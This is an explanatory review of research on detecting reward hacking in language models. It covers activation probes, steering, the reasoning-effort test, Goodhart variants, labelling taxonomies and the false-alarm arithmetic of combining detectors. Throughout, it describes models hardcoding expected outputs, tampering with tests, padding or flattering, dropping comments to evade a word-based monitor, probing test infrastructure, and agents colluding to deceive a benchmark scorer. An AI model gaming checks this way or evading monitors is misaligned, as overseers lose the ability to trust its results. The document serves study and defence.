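Jiang and colleagues checked whether the probe had learned something general by removing one type of shortcut from the hacking examples and then testing the probe on that type.

| Type left out of training | AUROC with it in training | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible inputs | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Storing the expected outputs in the program | 0.996 | 0.992 |
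| Tampering with the tests | 0.968 | 0.764 |

The first two results show less generalisation than they seem to, because special-casing and stored outputs are very similar. Both put answers to the visible tests into the program. The probe did much worse on test tampering, the only type in the table that changes a different file, so the trace is only partly shared even within programming.

On a different set of programming tasks, the main probe's AUROC fell to 0.634, while a version that weights the tokens differently reached 0.917. But the main probe did better, at 0.959 against 0.671, when the researchers trained both only on tasks with editable tests and evaluated them on tasks with protected tests. An operator could not have known in advance which version to use in a new environment.

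It is also unclear whether these probes detect a model's awareness that it is hacking. In the test on different tasks, one model wrote the programs and another read them, and the probes used the reader's activations. The reader had no plan to cheat, yet one probe still worked well. When Qwen3-8B reread its finished files, a probe on those activations scored 0.998, slightly higher than any probe on its activations while writing. The probes may therefore respond to what hacked code looks like. That matters little for monitoring code, but such probes might miss flattery and padded answers, which do not look like hacked code.

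When the researchers translated activations into related words, the words that best indicated cheating included "hardcoded", "TestCase" and "expected". These words describe particular programming tricks rather than a general idea of earning a score dishonestly.

Activations can still reveal hacks after the wording of the code changes. In another experiment, the researchers penalised an agent during training whenever a word-based detector flagged its code. The agent learned to leave out comments, and the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. An activation probe that wasn't used in the training flagged 96% of them. But a simple program that looked for expected outputs in the code also caught most of them, so the failure was specific to the word-based detector.

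### Why steering is weaker evidence

Meek and colleagues studied whether an internal direction found in programming tasks also matters elsewhere. A direction is a pattern of activation, and the projection measures how strongly the model's current state matches it. They took transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on impossible programming tasks and compared sentences where it planned a hack with sentences where it declined to. The activation patterns for the two groups overlapped, probably because both kinds of sentence come when the model is about to act, so the researchers subtracted one pattern from the other to remove the shared part.

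They then used the direction for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. One method, capping, leaves the activations alone unless the projection p exceeds a threshold τ, and then reduces it to τ:

new projection = min(p, τ).

Capping reduced the hacking rate on impossible tasks from 27% to 3% or less, without significantly changing how many ordinary tasks the model solved. Directions from the programming tasks also substantially reduced hacking on 309 natural-language tasks from School of Reward Hacks. This is some evidence that the two domains share a mechanism.

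The steering result is weaker evidence for a shared detector, because steering can work even if the direction does not distinguish hacks from honest answers. If hacks and honest answers in a new domain had the same distribution of projections onto that direction, a probe using it would have an AUROC of 0.5. Lowering every projection might still reduce hacking by making the model more cautious in general. Meek and colleagues also cut hacking on the programming tasks to 2% without a detector, by adding a list of rules to the prompt.

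The direction they found affects more than reward hacking. When the researchers steered the model towards it while the model wrote short stories, the characters told more lies. The activations were also distributed differently on the natural-language tasks than on the programming tasks, so the researchers used 91 examples to choose new thresholds. A detector that kept its threshold from the programming tasks could have flagged far too many answers or far too few.

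Beigi and colleagues used their detectors to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during training, and this worked even with a poor detector. The sycophancy detector had an AUROC of only 0.58 on code, but using it still lowered the rate of code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%.

The evidence for transfer from ordinary language to code has a similar gap. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) derived directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation from pairs of non-programming sentences. Each direction correctly ordered all 20 pairs held back for testing. This establishes that the model represents these concepts when it reads about them, but not that the directions indicate when the model itself is cheating.

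### Three parts of the same thought

The thought "this earns the score but is not the task" has at least two parts, a judgement about the task and a prediction about the score. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for both, and for reasoning about how to exploit the difference between the task and the score.

The researchers trained a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with a faulty test system that it could exploit in three ways. One was to return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects. At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same problems and proposed solutions, asked it about each ability, and recorded its activations just before it answered. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5 for evidence of each ability. For each ability, the probe direction was the average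 activation for high-scoring answers minus the average for low-scoring ones.

| What the probe looks for | AUROC | AUROC on an exploit type left out | Training step when it became detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 0.86 | 0.82 | About 22 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 0.90 | 0.86 | About 43 |
| Reasoning about an exploit | 0.85 | 0.81 | About 96 |

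Frequent hacking began only around step 164, so the probes could give an early warning. The small losses on unseen exploits are also encouraging. But the AUROCs measure how well a probe predicts the quality of the model's answer to a question, not how well it detects whether a run contains a hack, so they can't be compared with HackTrace's.

The three parts were also fairly distinct. Scores for reasoning about exploits had a correlation of 0.58 with scores for predicting the tests, but only 0.28 with scores for judging correctness. A single "hacking" probe might therefore respond to just one of the three. Honest programmers also predict what a test will accept.

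A model can have all three abilities without using them to cheat. When the researchers switched a hacking model to correct tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it still showed all three abilities in about 73% of cases when they questioned it about known hacks, almost the same as before. After they restored the faulty tests, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps. The abilities are a useful warning about what a model might do next, but they don't prove that it is hacking now, since this model kept them after it had mostly stopped.

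The opposite error is possible early in training, when a model may hack without recognising that its solution is wrong. At step 40, the model's reasoning presented 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%, and the reasoning described 74% as wrong. A probe for the thought "this is not the task" could miss the early hacks because the model doesn't have that thought yet.

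### Measuring effort instead

Hacks might instead have in common that they are easier than the real task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this idea to detect hacks that a model's written reasoning conceals. Their reasoning-effort test doesn't read activations. It checks how much of the reasoning the model needs before it can earn the reward:

1. Cut the model's reasoning short at several points.
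2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, and calculate the average proxy reward. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to use.
4. Calculate the area under this curve. A large area means that the model could earn the reward early. (This is not the same quantity as AUROC.)

In the invented example below, an honest model works out the answer gradually, while a hacking model copies an answer hidden in the prompt and then writes reasoning to justify it.

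| Share of reasoning used | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model's average reward | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Hacking model's average reward | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The test flags a response if its area is greater than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. This threshold needs no labelled hacks, but it is too high if the original model was already cheating.

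Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the correct answer appeared as the problem's ID number or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". In mathematics, the test's F1 score was over 65% higher than that of a 72-billion-parameter text monitor. In programming, it was over 30% higher than that of a 32-billion-parameter monitor. In one programming experiment, the test scored about 0.6 and the text monitor less than 0.1.

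The negative-number loophole shows the advantage. A model could reason normally about a problem and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. Its reasoning looked sound, but when the researchers cut that reasoning short, the model still gave negative answers, which the faulty checker also accepted.

The gains may be smaller against a current monitor, since the text monitors were Qwen2.5 models and read only the reasoning. The loopholes were also simple. When the researchers replaced a plain hint such as "12" with a calculation such as "3 × 3 + 3", the model had to work out the answer in writing, and the larger text monitor could catch the hack. Text monitoring and the effort test may therefore complement each other, because a hack that takes more reasoning is more likely to leave evidence in the text.

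The effort test should miss hacks that save no effort. An agent that must find a weakness in its container before it can alter a protected file may work harder than an honest one, and it cannot earn the reward until it has carried out the attack. A model that pads its answers to raise its score from a reward model may do the whole task before adding the padding. An agent that has learned the wrong goal takes no shortcut in training, because it does the work that earns the correct reward. In a group, one agent can do the work of finding an exploit that the others copy, so the test might catch the agents that copied it but miss the one that found it.

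False alarms are likely on easy tasks and multiple-choice questions, where an honest model may know or guess the answer before it starts to reason. The test also doesn't work on models that write no reasoning, so the researchers had to exclude one small model that learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any.

### Kinds that the probes have not covered

The probe studies mostly cover programming. HackTrace includes specification gaming and one form of reward tampering, editing a test file. Its agents could not alter a grader outside their own folder, exploit time limits or persuade a language-model judge, so it provides no evidence on those hacks. None of these studies trains a probe to detect an assistant that changes its user's preferences to get better ratings.

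The studies here only partly cover proxy gaming and reward-model overoptimisation. The detectors for sycophancy and length read the reward model, and Meek and colleagues' natural-language experiment tested steering. No study here runs the most direct test of a common trace, which would be to train a probe on a model's activations while it hacks coding tasks and then measure, at a fixed threshold, how well the probe catches the same model flattering users or padding its answers.

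Separate probes for multi-agent exploitation are designed to detect collusion, but none of these studies tests whether they also respond to single-agent hacking, or whether probes for single-agent hacking respond to collusion.

None of the studies tests a reward-hacking probe on goal misgeneralisation either, and there is reason to expect such a probe to fail. The hypothesis requires a model to represent a difference between the score and the task. The CoinRun agent may never have represented the coin as its task, so there may be no such difference for a probe to find.

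## How does a taxonomy constrain the design of detectors?

When Jiang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise only successful exploits, it learned to treat a tampered test file as evidence against reward hacking. A taxonomy of reward hacking can distort detectors in a similar way, because researchers use its categories as labels and collect the evidence they associate with those categories.

Researchers can classify a hack by its visible behaviour, by where the fault lies, by the mechanism that broke the link between the proxy and the true objective, or by the evidence needed to detect it. Each scheme can suggest a different detector for the same hack.

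### Classifying one hack in four ways

Suppose a reward model learns from human comparisons in which the better answer was usually longer, because informative answers tend to take more words. A chatbot trained with this reward model starts to write answers that are twice as long but no more informative.

| Basis of the scheme | Class of the padded answers | Detector that the class suggests |
|---|---|---|
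| Visible behaviour | Padding | A word count, or a judge that looks for unnecessary text |
| Location of the fault | Reward-model overoptimisation | A second judge with different faults |
| Mechanism | Causal Goodhart (explained below) | A test that changes an answer's length but keeps its content |
| Evidence needed | Hacks that require a second judgement of the same answer | Any affordable independent judgement, such as ratings by people |

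Reward hacks are easiest to classify by visible behaviour, because a reviewer needs only the record of a run. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks with visible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring an answer from metadata or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation. A detector for padded answers is easy to build, but it may flag a long answer that the user needed. It would also miss a chatbot that exploited the same reward model with a confident tone instead of padding.

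Classifying hacks by where the fault lies tells developers what to repair. Wang and colleagues' survey divides hacks into four levels. Feature-level hacks exaggerate surface traits such as length, and representation-level hacks skip the reasoning that a task requires. Evaluator-level hacks exploit a judge's blind spots, and environment-level hacks interfere with tools, tests or logs. The survey puts wordiness at the feature level, although a judge that overrates length also has a blind spot. The evaluator level differs in that the model treats the judge as something to manipulate. Two chatbots could write the same padded answer, one from habit and the other because it had learned what the judge likes, so a detector that reads only answers cannot separate the two levels.

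Classifying hacks by the evidence needed to detect them groups together those that one detector could catch. The earlier table of required evidence puts padding close to ordinary proxy gaming because detecting either requires a second judgement of success. An operator without one can see immediately that this detector is unavailable. Wang and colleagues sort detection methods by whether an operator can use them during training, while the model is answering, or afterwards. Timing matters for padding because an operator can compare early and late answers from training logs, but not from a single answer by a deployed chatbot.

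### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such breakdowns. In its model, a regulator (here, the developer) has a goal G but can measure only a proxy M, and accepts options where M is at least some threshold c.

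Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy contains noise:

M = G + noise.

This is the noisy proxy described earlier, where high scores overstate quality but the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. A developer can often deal with it by discounting the scores.

Discounting may not be enough when extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. An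 answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of about 0.72, while one that scores 10 has an expected quality of about 0.20, because a score that high almost certainly comes from a huge error.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to options unlike those anyone tested the proxy on. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. One is model insufficiency, where the proxy is a simplified formula that works only in the familiar range. Suppose an answer of w hundred words is worth w − 0.05w² points, but the reward model awards w points. On training answers of up to 200 words, the reward is at most 0.2 points too high. At 2,000 words, the reward model awards 20 points to an answer that is worth nothing.

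The other form is a change of regime, where the relationship is different in the extreme range. For example, an instrument may read wind speeds correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it. Taking more measurements below the limit won't reveal the fault. A detector for extremal Goodhart therefore has to detect when a system leaves the tested range, and someone then has to take new measurements there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply. The traffic controller that suddenly learned to stop a car on the ramp is a possible example.

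Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene in the system, not merely select from it. Someone who uses a wind-speed model to site windmills may find that the windmills themselves slow the wind. The original model could have been perfectly accurate, because the intervention is what changed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant list three cases:

- The regulator changes a shared cause of the goal and the metric. If a teacher coaches general test-taking skill, for instance, students' scores on two tests may become less closely related.
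- The regulator changes something that lies between the goal and the metric. If patients' health affects the doctors' notes and the notes determine a hospital's rating, editing the notes raises the rating without improving anyone's health.
- The regulator changes the metric directly, like a teacher who alters the grades.

The last two resemble tampering with a grader's inputs and tampering with the score itself.

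In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton use answer length as their example of causal Goodhart. Longer answers are better in the original data, so a detector that checks whether length correlates with quality there would find nothing wrong. The fault appears when someone lengthens an answer without adding information and the score rises.

Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. A developer who sees only a widening gap between proxy and true reward may therefore be unable to tell whether the cause is regressional, which calls for discounting the scores, or causal, which calls for repairing the reward model.

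### When another agent is involved

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call Campbell's law, the agent takes advantage of a selection that it knows the regulator will make. They write the regulator's metric as the regulator's goal plus an unrelated factor X, and the agent's metric as the agent's own goal multiplied by X:

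M(regulator) = G(regulator) + X

M(agent) = G(agent) × X

Suppose an agent draws up a shortlist from which a regulator will choose. Each option has a score, X, and a value to the agent, each of which is either +1 or −1. The agent shortlists only options where the two numbers are equal. Half the shortlist may still go against the agent's interests, so it looks neutral. But the regulator prefers high scores and tends to choose options where X is +1, and every shortlisted option with that score favours the agent. A detector that examines only the shortlist could miss this manipulation, because the bias appears after the regulator has chosen.

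In a cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the incentive by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. The agent may then raise the metric through a cause the regulator overlooked, as the breeders did. It may also select for the metric so hard that regressional or extremal effects appear. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a non-causal cobra effect.

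In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling curves might not hold for models that could. More recent agents can. Faisal reports that in the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Check that could reveal it |
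|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores include lucky errors | A second measure with independent errors |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches unfamiliar cases | A comparison with the tested range, then new measurements outside it |
| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy but not the goal | Changing the suspected feature alone and scoring again |
| Adversarial | An agent pursues a different goal | Records of what the agent knew and did, and of what the regulator then chose |

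These mechanisms are useful for choosing experiments, but they make poor labels for individual runs. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and the class can depend on who acts. When a teacher changes test scores, it is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial Goodhart if the teacher is an agent working under someone else's rules. Similarly, the class of the padded answers depends on whether we regard the chatbot as the developer's tool (causal) or as an agent responding to an incentive (adversarial). The transcripts are identical in both cases, so no detector could learn the distinction from them.

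The variants also don't match the usual list of hacks one to one. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) tried to fit an existing taxonomy of AI safety problems to them, hoping for a consistent classification. Goal misgeneralisation is hard to place because the reward can remain correct, as it did in CoinRun.

### How categories become labels

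To train or test a detector, researchers have to decide which runs count as positive examples. The detector then learns the boundary they drew, including any arbitrary parts of it.

Two current definitions of cheating cover different behavior. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan's definition, as Faisal describes it, covers tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Gray Swan would therefore count a run as cheating if the agent stayed in scope and obeyed every stated rule but defeated the purpose of its task. AISI probably would not, so a detector trained on its labels would learn to classify such runs as honest.

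Published cheating rates can therefore differ widely even on the same benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. One audit found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of successes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The audits covered different runs and did not all use the same denominator, so differing definitions cannot explain the whole difference. Still, a detector that looked accurate against one audit's labels might look inaccurate against another's.

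Finer categories describe hacks more precisely but leave fewer examples of each. The TRACE benchmark has 268 hacking transcripts across 54 types, or about five per type. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes a larger collection on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, with 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and only 45 are labeled "test tampering", 24 "self modification" and 15 "hidden backdoors".

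If a researcher trains a backdoor detector on 12 of those 15 reports and it catches all three of the others, the 95% interval for its recall still has a lower limit of about 44%. Catching all 45 tampering reports in a test would give a lower limit of about 92%, but would leave none for training. Merging categories provides more examples, but it helps only if the merged hacks leave similar evidence. For example, adding edited test files to the training data won't make a word count better at finding padding.

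Many runs also belong to more than one category. The thirteen labels with counts on the website appear 4,902 times, an average of about 1.4 per report. In the exploit chains that BenchShield found, the step that opened an exploit usually differed in type from the step that affected the outcome.

Giving each run a single label makes some of the training labels wrong when a run contains more than one kind of hack. Suppose a dataset has 40 hacks that only tamper with tests, 40 that only special-case them, and 20 that do both. If annotators label half of the mixed runs as tampering and the other half as special-casing, the special-casing detector will have 50 positive examples. The 10 mixed runs labeled as tampering will be among its negative examples, so a sixth of the runs with special-casing will train the detector to ignore special-casing.

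Researchers can avoid this by allowing several labels per run, or by training each detector only against honest runs. AISI's monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so if an agent reads an answer key and then edits the score, each action gets its own label. AISI also counts attempted exploits, so those that fail are not treated as examples of good behaviour. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

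### Hacks that are not on the list

A closed list of categories gives a detector no examples of hacks that nobody has thought of. In the website's collection, 1,555 of the 3,607 reports (43%) have the label "other misalignment." Some of these also have a more specific label, but the figure suggests that the named categories leave out a lot.

Trying to prevent the listed hacks can also make unlisted ones a larger share of the hacks that remain. Kouremetis gave models increasingly strict instructions, the strictest of which listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. A detector that only watched for web searches would therefore have caught a smaller share of the cheating.

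A benchmark can have the same limitation. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, adapted the planted exploits of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* to command-line tasks. The monitoring program detects only these exploits, so an agent could use a different one without raising the measured hacking rate. Efroni also varied how much the prompts revealed about the exploits, to test whether a warning can prevent "unknown unknown" hacks that it doesn't cover.

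The nearest equivalent for detectors is to leave one category out of training and test on it, as Jiang and colleagues did. This measures how well a detector handles a kind of hack that researchers know about but the detector wasn't trained on. The detector's recall could be lower on kinds that nobody has identified yet, because researchers tend to list the most obvious kinds first.

An operator could instead flag anything that differs from honest behaviour. This requires no list of hacks, but Cao and colleagues found that it can raise far more false alarms.

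### What it costs to combine detectors

Each extra detector adds false alarms, as in the two-signal example. Suppose six detectors each have a 2% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. The chance that none of them flags an honest run is 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, so together they flag 11.4% of honest runs. With 54 detectors, one for each type in TRACE, the figure would be 66%.

Whether an operator can accept 11.4% depends on how often agents cheat. The table compares one general detector with six specialised ones over 10,000 runs, using the lowest and highest cheating rates among the 20 models in Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker. It assumes that the general detector and the six combined each catch 90% of hacks.

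| Cheating rate | Detectors | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | One | 72 of 80 | 198 | 27% |
| 0.8% | Six | 72 of 80 | 1,132 | 6% |
| 62.8% | One | 5,652 of 6,280 | 74 | 99% |
| 62.8% | Six | 5,652 of 6,280 | 425 | 93% |

Using six detectors instead of one adds false alarms, which hardly matter for the model that cheats most. But for the model that cheats least, a reviewer would read about 17 flagged runs to find one hack, instead of about four.

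The operator can bring the combined false-positive rate back down to 2% by limiting each of the six detectors to about 0.34%, since 1 − 0.9966⁶ is about 0.02, but this lowers recall. If each detector's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for hacks and honest runs, a detector that catches 90% of its own kind of hack at a 2% false-positive rate catches only about 73% at 0.34%.

By this rough standard, a single general detector is better than specialised ones at a total false-positive rate of 2% if it catches more than about 73% of hacks on average. A general detector that caught 95% of four kinds of hack and 10% of the other two would average 67% if all six were equally common, so the specialised detectors would do better. If some kinds are much more common than others, the operator can give the detectors for those kinds a larger share of the permitted false alarms.

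Requiring at least two detectors to agree is a poor alternative when each detects only its own kind of hack. With six detectors, this rule would flag only 0.6% of honest runs, but combined recall would fall to about 9%, because a second detector would have to flag the hack by accident.

### Detectors that make the same mistakes

Real detectors' errors are rarely independent. If all six detectors flagged exactly the same honest runs, the combined false alarm rate would still be 2%. If no two ever flagged the same honest run, it would be 12%, so the 11.4% for independent errors is close to the worst case.

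Most real systems probably fall in between. Suppose 1% of honest runs set off every detector, perhaps because the agent repaired a faulty test file, and each detector's other false alarms are independent. Each detector still has a false-positive rate of 2%, but the combined rate is about 6.9%. An operator can measure the combined rate by running all the detectors on the same honest runs, which is safer than calculating it from each detector's separate rate.

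A second detector adds less when it catches mostly the same hacks as the first. Suppose one detector catches 90 of 100 hacks and another catches 80. If their misses are independent, the second should catch about eight of the ten that the first missed. If the second catches only hacks that the first also catches, it adds only false alarms. EvilGenie reports a similar result, with held-out tests bringing only a minimal improvement over a language-model judge. Detectors that use different categories of evidence may still catch the same hacks.

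### How far the tracker's rates apply

Gray Swan's rates come from test scenarios, so they don't estimate how often these models cheat in ordinary use. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In that scenario, about 92% of the general detector's flags would be correct, while in the others every flag would be false.

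The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1%, but according to Faisal, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that range, the share of flags that are correct rises from 35% to 79% for the general detector and from 9% to 40% for the six detectors combined.

The tracker's headline rate also combines different kinds of cheating, while a specialised detector targets only one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% were divided equally among the three kinds Faisal lists, each would occur in about 0.27% of runs. If a detector for one of them had 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, only about one in nine of its flags would be correct. Dividing hacks into finer categories therefore makes each detector's target rarer and leaves fewer examples for training it.

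All these calculations concern detectors that only observe. Developers may also want to penalise the hacks that a detector flags, but Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor indicator of how well it worked during training.
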